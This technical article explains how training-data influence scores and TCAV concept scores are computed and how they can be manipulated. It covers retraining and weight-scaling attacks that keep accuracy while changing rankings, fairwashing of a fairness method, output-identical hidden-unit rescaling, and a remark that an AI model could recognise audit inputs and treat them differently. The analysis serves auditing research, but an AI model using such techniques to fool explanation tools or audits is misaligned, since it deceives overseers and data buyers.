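# Manipulating training-data influence rankings and concept-based explanations

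## How influence scores and concept scores are computed, and where they can be altered

A machine-learning model is a function whose adjustable numbers, called parameters, are set by training on a large collection of examples. The parameters explain very little by themselves, because there may be billions of them and none is labelled, so researchers have built tools that describe a model's behaviour in terms a person can check. An influence score estimates how much the model's loss on a test example, which measures how badly the model does on that example, would change if one training example counted for more or less. A concept score relates the model's behaviour to an idea that a person has defined. For example, it can estimate how strongly stripes raise the output for "zebra".

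Influence scores and concept scores were first used for debugging, where people have little reason to manipulate them. Influence scores can now also determine how much each data vendor is paid, and concept scores can support a developer's claim that a model does not rely on gender or race. People affected by these uses may want to change the scores while keeping the model otherwise looking the same, and researchers have found several ways to do this.

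### Influence scores

The direct way to measure what a training example contributed is to remove it, train the model again, and see how far the loss on the test example has moved. Nobody can afford that for every example in a large training set. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a shortcut from robust statistics, the influence function, which needs no retraining. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on the example $z$, and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples. Now give one training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss. The minimum shifts a little, and the loss on the test example shifts with it. The influence score is the rate of that second change at $\epsilon=0$:

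$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. Extra weight on $z$ pushes the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse gives the parameter change, which is larger in directions where the training loss is nearly flat and smaller where it curves steeply. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. The test gradient then converts the parameter change into a change in the test loss.

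For example, suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, which it predicts for every example, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. A hundred training numbers average 3, so $\hat\theta=3$, and the Hessian is 1. One of the training numbers is 6, and the test number is 4. The training gradient is $3-6=-3$, the test gradient is $3-4=-1$, and the influence score is $-(-1)(1)(-3)=-3$. Removing an example is the same as giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, so the formula predicts that deleting the 6 will raise the test loss by 0.03. Actually deleting it lowers the average to about 2.97 and raises the test loss by 0.0308. A training number of 1 gets a score of $+2$, because more weight on it would move the prediction away from 4.

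The derivation holds only at the minimum of a strictly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Koh and Liang found that predicted changes closely matched actual ones for logistic regression on handwritten digits. Neural networks usually violate the conditions (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*), and influence estimates for them can be inaccurate.

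Logistic regression is also where many of the manipulation experiments take place, so its version of the formula is worth having. The model predicts a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ from a weighted sum $\theta^\top x$ of the input's features, and the score becomes

$$-\,y_{\text{test}}\,y\;\sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top x_{\text{test}})\;\sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x)\;x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}x$$

where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Each $\sigma$ factor is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Training examples that the model gets badly wrong therefore carry more influence, and anything that alters the model's confidence alters the scores, even if every predicted label stays put.

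*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) ranks training examples by adding up each one's scores over a whole test set and sorting the totals in decreasing order, with the most valuable examples at the top. Papers use different signs for these scores. In Koh and Liang's convention, a negative score marks a helpful example, since giving it extra weight lowers the test loss. Sindlinger and colleagues drop the minus sign, so a positive score means helpful. Yadav and colleagues print the formula with the minus sign but still treat the highest scores as the most valuable. Taken literally, this would put the most harmful examples at the top, so their ranking presumably uses the flipped sign. An example can rise in the ranking because its own score has increased or because other examples' scores have decreased.

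The expensive part of all this is the Hessian. A model with $p$ parameters has a $p\times p$ Hessian, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang get round this with approximations that never write the matrix out, but a cheaper score leaves it out altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single training step. A step of size $\eta$ on the example $z$ lowers the loss on another example $z'$ by roughly $\eta$ times the dot product of the two loss gradients. Their method, TracIn, sums these products over checkpoints, the copies of the parameters $\theta_i$ that engineers save during training:

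$$\sum_{i} \eta_i\, \nabla L(\theta_i,z)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_i,z')$$

The bare dot product at one set of parameters is the gradient-dot score. It equals the influence function with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian and the sign reversed, so a positive value means that training on $z$ helps with $z'$. Leaving out the Hessian saves computation but can make the scores misleading. When Koh and Liang left it out for a classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the same label as the test image looked helpful, even though many of the harmful images also had that label.

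Setting $z'=z$ gives an example's self-influence, which tends to be large for examples that are unusual to the model. Garima and colleagues used it to find labelling errors. They changed the labels of 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and sorted the images by self-influence. The first fifth of TracIn's list contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. The first fifth of the list from the influence function, which was practical for them to compute only for the network's last layer, contained less than half.

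The Shapley value comes from the theory of how partners should divide the proceeds of a joint venture, and *Data Shapley* (2019) applies it to training data. Participants, which may be single examples or whole data owners, join the training set one at a time. A participant's Shapley value is the average improvement in the model's performance when it joins, taken over all possible orders of joining. If two vendors bring identical data that lifts accuracy from 50% to 70%, removing either one leaves accuracy at 70%, but each has a Shapley value of 10 points (the average of 20 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second). The formula is the only one, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, including that data which never changes performance gets a value of zero and that data with equal contributions gets equal values. The number of calculations grows exponentially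 with the size of the training set, so the usual estimate, as *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes, averages over a sample of random orders and cuts each one short when further additions hardly change performance.

### Concept scores

An influence ranking does not show what the model responds to in an input. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to ask this in terms of human concepts. Their running example is whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras.

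The analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs, which together form the probe set. The probe set need not come from the training data, and it can be small. Some of Kim and colleagues' experiments used 30 images from a search engine. The analyst then runs the photographs through the network and records each one's activations at a chosen layer. These activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A linear classifier finds a flat boundary that separates the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the arrow at right angles to that boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

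The next ingredient is a set of zebra photographs. For each photograph $x$, the analyst asks whether the network's raw output for "zebra" would rise or fall if the activations moved a tiny distance along the CAV. That is a directional derivative, and it reduces to a dot product:

$$S(x)=\nabla h_{\text{zebra}}(f(x))\cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ stands for the activations, $h_{\text{zebra}}$ for the rest of the network from that layer up to the zebra output, and $v$ for the CAV. The TCAV score (the T stands for "testing") is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. If 180 out of 200 photographs give a positive value, the score is 0.9. A score near 1 means that the concept almost always pushes towards the class, and a score near 0 means that it almost never does. A random direction would be expected to score 0.5. The score depends only on the sign of $S(x)$, though Kim and colleagues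 note that a measure could also include its size, and some later papers use an average magnitude instead.

Any two sets of photographs will yield a CAV, even when both sets are random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with a fresh set of random non-concept photographs each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the resulting scores differ from 0.5 on average, with a stricter threshold (a Bonferroni correction) to allow for more than one hypothesis, and report only the CAVs that pass. This is a sensible guard against chance results, but it doesn't detect deliberate manipulation, because only the random photographs change between runs. A doctored set of striped photographs, or a doctored model, stays the same in all 500 runs, and the test can't distinguish the consistent distortion it produces from a real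 effect.

The TCAV score can vary between runs even when nobody has tampered with it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same model and concept may give 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to one over the number of random photographs, but the TCAV score does not necessarily stabilize with it. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, attribute the instability to the counting of signs. When a concept has little real effect, $S(x)$ is close to zero, and a tiny change in the CAV turns many positive values negative. They propose a smooth count instead, in which a value near zero counts as about a half. These near-zero values are presumably also the easiest to manipulate deliberately.

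There is also more than one way to draw the arrow. Instead of training a classifier, the analyst can take the average activation of the concept photographs, subtract the average activation of the non-concept photographs, and use the difference as the CAV:

$$v=\bar a_{\text{concept}}-\bar a_{\text{non-concept}}$$

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call the difference of means a pattern CAV and the classifier's direction a filter CAV. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a classifier gives the direction from which it is easiest to read off whether the concept is present, while a difference of means gives the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. These directions can differ greatly. If the photographs also vary a lot in brightness, for example, a good classifier will tilt its direction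 to cancel out the brightness, so it no longer points along stripes alone.

Pahde and colleagues built a two-dimensional example in which the model's output depends on the direction $(1,-1)$ and the concept lies along $(1,1)$. These directions are at right angles, so the model's sensitivity to the concept should be zero. When the concept direction is computed as a difference of means, the measured sensitivity is zero however they rotate the background noise. With a classifier CAV, it changes with the angle of the noise, even though that angle is unrelated to both the concept and the model.

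They also trained three networks on synthetic pictures of birds in which a single body part defines each class and is the only valid clue. The TCAV score for that part should then be as far from 0.5 as possible. Difference-of-means CAVs reached that extreme on all three networks, while classifier CAVs reached it on only one. Classifier CAVs are still better for telling whether a concept is present in a given picture. For measuring sensitivity, the evidence favours the difference of means, though most of it comes from the group that proposed that method, in settings the group designed. Changing the fitting method can change a score even when the data and the model stay the same, which is what matters for manipulation.

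*Concept Influence* (2026) combines the two calculations. It replaces the test gradient in the influence function with the gradient of the model's activation along a concept direction, which identifies the training examples that contributed most to that concept. The resulting score depends on the concept direction in addition to everything an influence score depends on.

### Who holds the inputs

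A dishonest party could skip the calculation and report false numbers. Yadav and colleagues explain that this is risky for influence scores because honest scores all come from the same formula, which gives a table of them a regular structure. An auditor who can submit test examples can therefore detect invented scores with a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of input features. It is safer for the dishonest party to carry out the calculation correctly on inputs that have already been altered, and there are five inputs that can be altered.

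| Input | Where it enters | Who usually holds it | What an alteration could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Influence scores directly, concept scores through the model | Data supplier | Editing, copying or inventing samples |
| Trained model | Both | Developer | Further training towards the wanted scores |
| Probe set | Concept scores | Auditor, or a developer who provides the examples | Swapping or subtly editing the concept images |
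| Test inputs | The test examples for influence, the zebra photographs for TCAV | Auditor, or a developer who evaluates its own model | Picking inputs that give a convenient answer |
| Estimator settings | Both | Whoever runs the calculation | Choice of layer, type of CAV, treatment of the Hessian, random seed |

In practice, the holders named in the middle column can overlap. In the set-up of Yadav and colleagues, a data provider supplies the training data, and an "influence calculator" trains the model, holds the test set and computes the scores. The calculator therefore controls three of the four inputs that influence scores need, all except the training data. Yadav and colleagues assume that it misbehaves only during training. A capable AI model might in principle be a holder too, if it writes part of the training data for its successor, helps to run the audit, or recognises the test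 inputs and processes them differently.

### What it means for predictions to stay the same

Altering a model to change its explanation began with work on feature attributions, which score the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained image classifiers so that their heatmaps highlighted irrelevant regions, which lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved that a model's maker can give it almost any gradient explanation without changing its outputs on the data.

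Those two results differ a good deal in how much stays the same, and the phrase "predictions unchanged" can hide the difference. The honest model is the product of ordinary training, and the manipulated model is the altered one. The two are accuracy-matched if their test accuracy is similar. Heo and colleagues use this standard, as do Yadav and colleagues, who separately report the attacks that lower accuracy by no more than three percentage points. The standard is loose because two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of the test examples if they make their mistakes on different ones. Anyone who has both models can find the disagreements in minutes, but an auditor normally has only one.

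Label-identical models give the same predicted label to every input, though their confidence may differ. For example, multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by three changes no labels, but it raises the confidence of a 73% prediction to 95%. Output-identical models also give the same probabilities, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart.

Two models can agree on every real input and still disagree on others. Anders and colleagues illustrate this with a bank whose lending model gives a weight of 0.9 to the applicant's gender and 0.1 to income, so the gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. The quantity $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes}$ is then zero for every real applicant, so the bank can add a thousand times that quantity to the model's weighted sum without changing any decisions. The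 weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes. Gender looks negligible beside the other two, although it affects decisions exactly as much as before. An auditor could detect the difference by inventing an applicant with an income of 1 and taxes of 0.41, for whom the manipulated model's weighted sum is 10 lower than the original's.

The trick works because training determines how a model behaves on data like the training data but leaves much of its other behavior undetermined. Real data fill only a thin slice of the space of possible inputs, and gradients that point out of the slice can take almost any value without reducing accuracy. Anders and colleagues proved this for gradients with respect to the input. Their theorem does not directly cover influence scores, which depend on gradients with respect to the parameters, or TCAV scores, which depend on gradients and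 activations at a hidden layer. Training leaves similar freedom in these quantities, however, and in a hidden layer one can find it by hand.

Suppose a layer has two units whose activations can only be zero or positive, as is common, and the zebra output is the first activation minus the second. The output's gradient is $(1,-1)$. If the classifier CAV for stripes is $(2,1)$, the directional derivative is $2-1=1$ for every photograph, and the TCAV score is 1. Doubling all the weights into the first unit and halving the weight out of it doubles the first activation but leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. The gradient, however, becomes $(0.5,-1)$. The classifier now needs only half the weight on the first activation to draw the same boundary, so the CAV becomes $(1,1)$. (This is exact if the classifier has no penalty on large weights; the usual software adds one, which makes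 the numbers approximate.) The directional derivative is then $0.5-1=-0.5$ for every photograph, and the TCAV score falls from 1 to 0.

This particular change does not alter the directional derivative along a difference-of-means CAV. If the CAV started at $(2,1)$, it becomes $(4,1)$, and the derivative is still $0.5\times4-1=1$. The gradient-dot score does change, because the gradients for the weights leading into the unit halve and the gradient for the weight leading out doubles. This can reorder the training examples. In the influence function, the Hessian changes by matching factors, which cancel the effect if the Hessian is inverted exactly. The approximations that people use for deep networks do not guarantee this cancellation.

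## Retraining a classifier to lift chosen training points in the influence ranking

Rescaling a hidden unit by hand can reorder the training examples in the influence ranking, but it gives the manipulator little control over which ones rise. Yadav and colleagues developed an attack that provides this control. It searches for weights that put a chosen training example at the top of the ranking and still classify test images about as well as before. The figures below come from their 2024 preprint. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026) published the work under a new title, *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, with an abstract that still mentions only logistic regression.

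A data vendor has a financial motive to manipulate the ranking because it earns more when its examples rank higher. Good data are hard to collect, and some data, such as DNA records, may be impossible to alter. A vendor can therefore earn more from data it already has by colluding with the influence calculator, which trains the model and computes the scores. The calculator leaves the training data and test set unchanged and cheats only in training, where it replaces the honest weights $\theta^*$ with manipulated weights $\theta'$.

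The one-parameter example from earlier, with a prediction of 3 and a test number of 4, shows why this can work. There the training number 6 had a helpful score of $-3$ and the training number 1 had a harmful score of $+2$. Suppose the calculator releases a model that predicts 5. The test loss is still 0.5, because this model misses the test number by 1, as the honest model does. But the prediction is now above 4 instead of below it, so the 6 pulls it further from 4 and the 1 pulls it closer. Their scores become $+1$ and $-4$, and the ranking of all hundred training numbers reverses.

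Every step of that calculation is correct, but the formula's derivation assumes a model at the minimum of the training loss, and a model that predicts 5 isn't at that minimum. Giving the 6 some extra weight and retraining without the manipulation would still move the prediction from 3 towards 4 and lower the test loss.

### The objective

From here on a high score means a helpful example. (The pseudo-code in the appendix of Yadav and colleagues leaves out the minus sign of the formula, which supports this reading of their ranking.) Summed over the test set, the score of a training example $z$ is then

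$$V_\theta(z)=s_\theta^\top\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta),\qquad s_\theta=H_\theta^{-1}\sum_i\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test},i},\theta)$$

Each training example's score is the dot product of its own gradient with a shared vector $s_\theta$. To rank a target first, the attacker needs weights at which this product is larger for the target than for any other example. A well-trained classifier is near a minimum of the test loss, where the slopes are small, so a modest step can reverse the summed test gradient, as the step from 3 to 5 did. This is probably a large part of why the attack reduces accuracy so little.

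The attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\theta'-\theta^*\|\le C}\;-V_{\theta'}(z_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z\in S}V_{\theta'}(z)$$

where $S$ contains every training example that currently ranks above the target. The first term raises the target's score. The second lowers the average score of its rivals, and a rival drops out of $S$ once the target overtakes it. When $S$ is empty, the target is in first place.

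The radius $C$ is the maximum Euclidean distance the weights may move from their original values. If a step takes them outside this radius, the algorithm moves them back inside. The objective does not include accuracy, so the attacker relies on nearby weights giving similar accuracy and checks this afterwards.

The objective has many local minima, so Yadav and colleagues ran each attack from five random starting points within the radius, for 100 steps each. They also tried four radii and two learning rates. The success rates they report are the best over the radii and starting points. This is fair for an attacker who can make unlimited attempts, but a single attempt would do worse.

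### Differentiating through the inverse Hessian

Gradient descent on this objective requires the derivative of every score with respect to the weights, and the scores contain $H^{-1}$, which also depends on the weights. The largest classifier in the experiments has about 207,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 43 billion entries and would take up about 170 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Koh and Liang's approximations compute the scores without forming the full matrix, but the attacker must also differentiate those scores.

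Yadav and colleagues get around this in two steps. They first write the objective as a weighted sum of influence scores, where the target has weight $-1$, each rival has weight $1/|S|$, and all other examples have weight zero. Every score has the same form, so the sum reduces to a single product $a^\top H^{-1}b$, where $a$ is the summed test gradient and $b$ is the weighted sum of the training gradients.

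The second step removes the inverse. The derivative of $H^{-1}$ is $-H^{-1}(\nabla H)H^{-1}$, so every inverse in the gradient ends up multiplying either $a$ or $b$. The attacker computes $p=H^{-1}a$ and $q=H^{-1}b$ once, treats them as constants, and differentiates

$$a^\top q+p^\top b-p^\top Hq$$

At the current weights, this expression has the same value and gradient as $a^\top H^{-1}b$. $H$ appears in it only in a product with a vector, which PyTorch can differentiate without building $H$ itself. The attacker recomputes $p$ and $q$ after each step.

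The memory saving made the experiments possible. One forward and backward pass through the model with roughly 206,000 parameters had not fit on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, but with the saving it took 7 gigabytes. For a model with 5,000 parameters, memory use fell from 8 gigabytes to 1.7.

### What the attack achieved

Yadav and colleagues used three collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds of cats and dogs) and Caltech-101 (assorted objects). They used ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, to turn each photograph into 2,048 numbers, then trained a linear classifier on those numbers. They split each test set in half. The attacker optimised the ranking on one half, and they measured accuracy on the other. For each collection they drew 50 training images at random, leaving out any that already ranked high enough, and attacked them one at a time.

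| | CIFAR-10 | Oxford-IIIT Pet | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 3,680 | 6,941 |
| Accuracy of the honest model | 89.8% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Targets moved to rank 1, at most 3 points of accuracy lost | 64% | 88% | 74% |
| Targets moved to rank 1, no limit (points lost) | 90% (5.7) | 94% (5.4) | 85% (3.8) |
| Targets moved into the top 300, at most 3 points lost | 76% | 88% | 74% |

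Each success is a separate model retrained for one target, so a rate of 64% means that 32 models each lifted one image. The 85% for Caltech-101 is odd because 85% of 50 targets is 42.5. Either the number of targets was different for that dataset or the figure contains an error.

On two of the three collections, getting a target into the top 300 was no easier than getting it to first place. It seems that once a target starts to climb, it usually reaches first place. This fits with all the training points sharing the vector $s_\theta$, because weights that turn $s_\theta$ towards the target's gradient also turn it away from most of the other gradients.

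As a baseline, Yadav and colleagues tried the obvious way to make an example more important, training on it more often. This never brought a target to rank 1. When accuracy could fall by no more than three points, it brought 10% of the Pet targets, 8% of the Caltech-101 targets and none of the CIFAR-10 targets into the top 300. With no limit on accuracy loss, it brought every Pet target into the top 300, but the classifier's accuracy fell by 87.3 points, to about 5%.

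The logistic formula suggests why the baseline does so badly. One factor in an example's score is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, and training on an example shrinks that probability. A model trained on the target thousands of times fits it almost perfectly, so the target's gradient and score are both close to zero. The baseline raises the target's real effect on the model, but the influence score measures the effect of giving the target slightly more weight. Beating this baseline is therefore weak evidence that the attack is close to optimal.

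Building up the objective one part at a time gives a better indication of which parts matter. The goal here was to lift the chosen training points into the top ten. Each cell gives the success rate with a loss of at most three percentage points of accuracy, followed by the rate with no limit on the loss.

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | Oxford-IIIT Pet | Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the target's score only | 44% / 64% | 64% / 70% | 52% / 72% |
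| Also lower the current top ten | 60% / 72% | 74% / 74% | 68% / 68% |
| Lower everything above the target instead | 60% / 80% | 88% / 88% | 74% / 77% |
| The same, from several random starts | 64% / 90% | 88% / 94% | 74% / 85% |

In the column that matters for concealment, most of the gain comes from lowering the influence scores of competing examples. Raising only the target's score may not improve its rank, because the same change of weights may raise many other examples' scores too. Lowering only the current top ten helps, but Yadav and colleagues found that the search then easily gets stuck in local minima. Random starts add almost nothing when accuracy must stay within three points, but they help when the attacker may move further from the original weights and so has more space to search.

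Pet has the smallest training set and the highest success rates. Yadav and colleagues had expected this because fewer examples compete for the top places. Their explanation is plausible but has little support, since the datasets differ in much besides size, and with 50 targets, a rate of 64% has a sampling error of about 13 percentage points either way.

A vendor gains little from lifting one image out of 50,000, so attacking many targets at once matters more in the payment scenario. The attacker adds up the single-target objectives and looks for one set of weights that works for all the targets. Yadav and colleagues drew random target sets of up to 100 images and kept the loss of accuracy below three points. Success rates rose with the size of the target set and fell when the attack had to reach a larger top $k$.

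The second finding doesn't fit the paper's definition of success as the fraction of the target set that reaches the top $k$. Increasing $k$ cannot push out a target that was already there, and with 100 targets and $k = 1$ the fraction could never exceed 1%. The reported pattern makes more sense if the rate is the share of the top $k$ places that targets fill. On that reading, the experiment shows that a colluding vendor can take most of a few top places, but leaves open whether the vendor can lift most of a large holding of training points.

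### Easy targets and impossible ones

Targets were easiest to lift when they started near the top or bottom of the original ranking. Scores at both ends are large in magnitude, and Yadav and colleagues found that large scores also react most strongly to changes in the weights. The same happens in the toy model. At a prediction of 3, a training number $z$ has a helpfulness score of $z-3$, which changes at a rate of $2-z$ as the prediction rises, so numbers far from the average have both a large score and a large rate of change. A harmful example becomes helpful when the model's error changes sign.

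Yadav and colleagues picked their targets at random. A vendor who can choose which of its samples to push would choose from the two ends of the ranking, so the success rates in the table are probably too low for that vendor.

Some targets never moved far enough even with a large radius, so Yadav and colleagues asked whether some are out of reach for every possible model. They proved that for logistic regression and any $k$, there is a training set, a test set and a target such that no choice of weights brings the target into the top $k$.

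The construction uses a test set with one example, which has a first feature of 1, zeros elsewhere, and the label $+1$. The training set contains an exact copy of this example and a mirror image, whose first feature is $-1$ but whose label is still $+1$. Each remaining training example uses one of the other features. The copy and the mirror image pull the first weight in opposite directions. In the logistic formula the two $\sigma$ factors are always positive, and for these data the Hessian has no cross terms between the first feature and the others. Changing the weights can therefore change the size of the two scores but not their signs. In every model the copy is helpful and the mirror image is harmful, so the mirror image can never rank above the copy. If the training set contains $k$ copies, the mirror image can never enter the top $k$.

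(The printed proof keeps the minus sign, which swaps the roles: the example that can never reach the top is then the exact copy of the test example. As a statement about valuable data that would be perverse, since nothing could be more helpful than the copy. Exchanging the two examples repairs it.)

The theorem gives a data buyer very little protection. It guarantees that one unreachable target exists in a specially constructed dataset, but gives no estimate of how many exist in CIFAR-10 and no way to recognise them. The argument also depends heavily on having a single test example. With thousands of test images, the total score is a sum of contributions whose relative sizes depend on the weights, so its sign can change when the weights change.

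The theorem also does not explain the failures in the experiments. Random restarts raised the unlimited success rate on CIFAR-10 from 80% to 90%, so the search had missed at least some reachable targets.

### How much an outsider would notice

The two models are matched only in accuracy, although Yadav and colleagues describe them as indistinguishable by their test predictions. Even so, an outsider who sees only the manipulated CIFAR-10 model, which is about 87% accurate, has no reason to suspect that 90% was achievable. Someone with the training data could quickly retrain the linear classifier honestly on the same ready-made features, and should get higher accuracy and a different influence ranking. Yadav and colleagues accept this limit, claiming only that the attack escapes detection by people without access to the training pipeline or its logs.

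The attack also depends on knowing the test set. When Yadav and colleagues recomputed the ranking on the half of the test set that the attacker had not used, the targets ranked lower, and the success rate recovered only as $k$ grew. Fresh test images from the same source are therefore a real obstacle for a vendor who needs first place, though they may not matter to one who only needs a place in the top few hundred. In the market described here, the calculator chooses the test images.

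Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) warn in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that influence functions are often imprecise when a model has at least as many parameters as training examples. The Pet classifier has about 76,000 weights and 3,680 training images, and the Caltech-101 classifier has a similar imbalance. Even before the attack, the rankings on those two collections may therefore be a poor guide to what each image contributed, which weakens the idea that the attack replaces a true ranking with a false one. The attack is still just as much a threat to a buyer who pays by the ranking.

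### Deep networks and language models

All of these results concern linear classifiers. Yadav and colleagues leave larger models to future work, and there appears to be no published extension of their attack to deep networks or language models. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes a wider gap in the literature, where few studies consider participants who manipulate attribution scores while keeping the model useful.

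It is hard to predict whether this attack would be easier or harder on a deep network. A deep network has far more weights to adjust, and Heo and colleagues have already retrained such networks to give false heatmaps. But each step of the attack needs two inverse-Hessian products, which take a lot of computation and are unreliable for deep networks. An attacker could optimise against whatever approximation the influence calculation uses, but nobody seems to have tested how well the result would hold under a different approximation.

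Evidence suggests that influence scores in deep networks change easily when something other than the model changes. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* reports that imperceptible changes to a test image can greatly alter which training examples appear important without changing the image's predicted label. Wang et al. (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, raised payments for image classification and text generation by altering the data. A language model developer may not need to retrain anything. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (2026) compares several families of attribution methods and warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the one that supports the desired claim, despite negative results from the others. The model would be unaltered, so it would lose no accuracy.

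## Rescaling weights so that scores change and predictions do not

The targeted retraining attack needs a long search and usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Yadav and colleagues also tried a much simpler attack, which multiplies every weight of a logistic regression by the same positive number. The scaled model predicts the same labels as the original, so its accuracy is unchanged, but the two models' influence rankings can be quite different.

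Suppose a model has one feature with a weight of 1, and two training examples with positive labels, at $x=1$ and $x=3$. For a positive test example with a positive feature, the logistic formula differs between the two only in $\sigma(-\theta x)\,x$, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label times the feature. At weight 1 this is 0.269 for the example at 1 and 0.142 for the example at 3, so the first is more helpful. The model already gives the second example's label a probability of 95%, so more training weight on that example would help little. When the model's weight is scaled down to 0.2, the values become 0.450 and 1.063, and the second example ranks first.

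A much smaller change would have been enough. The two examples swap places at a weight of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, where the model's confidence in them is 67% and 89% instead of 73% and 95%.

The attacker controls only the multiplier, so scaling can't promote a chosen example the way retraining can. When the multiplier is very small, every $\sigma$ factor is close to one half, and the ranking no longer reflects how well the model fits each example. When it is very large, the factors for correctly classified examples shrink towards zero, and the examples the model gets wrong dominate both ends of the ranking.

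### An attack on a fairness method

Yadav and colleagues tested scaling on a method for making classifiers fairer, which Li and Liu proposed in 2022. The method first trains an ordinary base model. For each training example $z_i$ it then computes an influence score on the loss, $I_{\text{util}}(z_i)$, and a similar estimate of the example's effect on unfairness, $I_{\text{fair}}(z_i)$. It uses these to choose a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 for every example:

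$$\min_w \sum_i w_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i I_{\text{fair}}(z_i)=-f_{\text{fair}},\qquad \sum_i w_i I_{\text{util}}(z_i)\le 0$$

Here $f_{\text{fair}}$ is the unfairness of the base model. The first condition requires the predicted change to cancel this unfairness, and the second rules out a predicted rise in the loss. The experiments used a version with two extra settings to balance these aims. Finally, the method trains a new model from scratch on the reweighted data.

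The attacker trains the base model and passes on the scaled weights, while everyone else follows the method honestly. Yadav and colleagues measured the result by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Positive labels in each group | People in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income of at least 50,000 dollars | Men, women | 31.2%, 11.3% | 15,060 |
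| COMPAS | Rearrest within two years | White, non-white | 60.9%, 51.8% | 1,233 |
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | Split at age 30 | 74.2%, 64.3% | 200 |

On all three datasets, the attack made the final models less fair but left their accuracy about the same. It widened the gap between the groups by up to 16 percentage points, which is a lot given that the labels themselves differ between the groups by 20 points in Adult and by 9 or 10 in the other two datasets.

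The gap did not rise smoothly with the multiplier. Yadav and colleagues note that this hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only one multiplier that works. But it makes the largest gap harder to interpret, because the largest of several measured gaps will be large partly by chance. With 200 people in the German Credit test, a measured gap has a standard error of at least about 6 points, though comparing two models on the same people cancels some of that error. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the pattern also appears in the Adult test, with 15,060 people.

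The attack hides the cause of the unfairness better than it hides the unfairness itself. Anyone who knows which group each person belongs to can measure the gap in the final model. A wide gap would look like a failure of the fairness method, and few people would think to examine the base model.

A calibration check should reveal a large multiplier, because scaling changes all the probabilities. The check tests, for example, whether about 70% of the people given a 70% probability have the positive label. A simple version finds the multiplier that gives the lowest loss on fresh labelled data, which should be near 1 for an unmanipulated model.

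It need not be exactly 1, however. Yadav and colleagues trained their base models with a penalty on large weights, as is common, and this penalty shrinks the weights of an unmanipulated model too. In the one-feature example, ordinary training with some penalty would produce a weight of 0.2, so a developer could defend that weight by claiming to have used a stronger penalty. This defense is weaker with many features, because a stronger penalty, unlike scaling, also changes the weights relative to one another.

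### Changes that leave every output identical

Some changes to a neural network leave every probability the same, so a calibration check can't detect them. One is the earlier rescaling of a hidden unit, which works for any rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type that outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and zero otherwise. The developer multiplies the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and divides its outgoing weights by $c$. If $c$ is a power of two, even the rounding in the computer's arithmetic normally stays the same.

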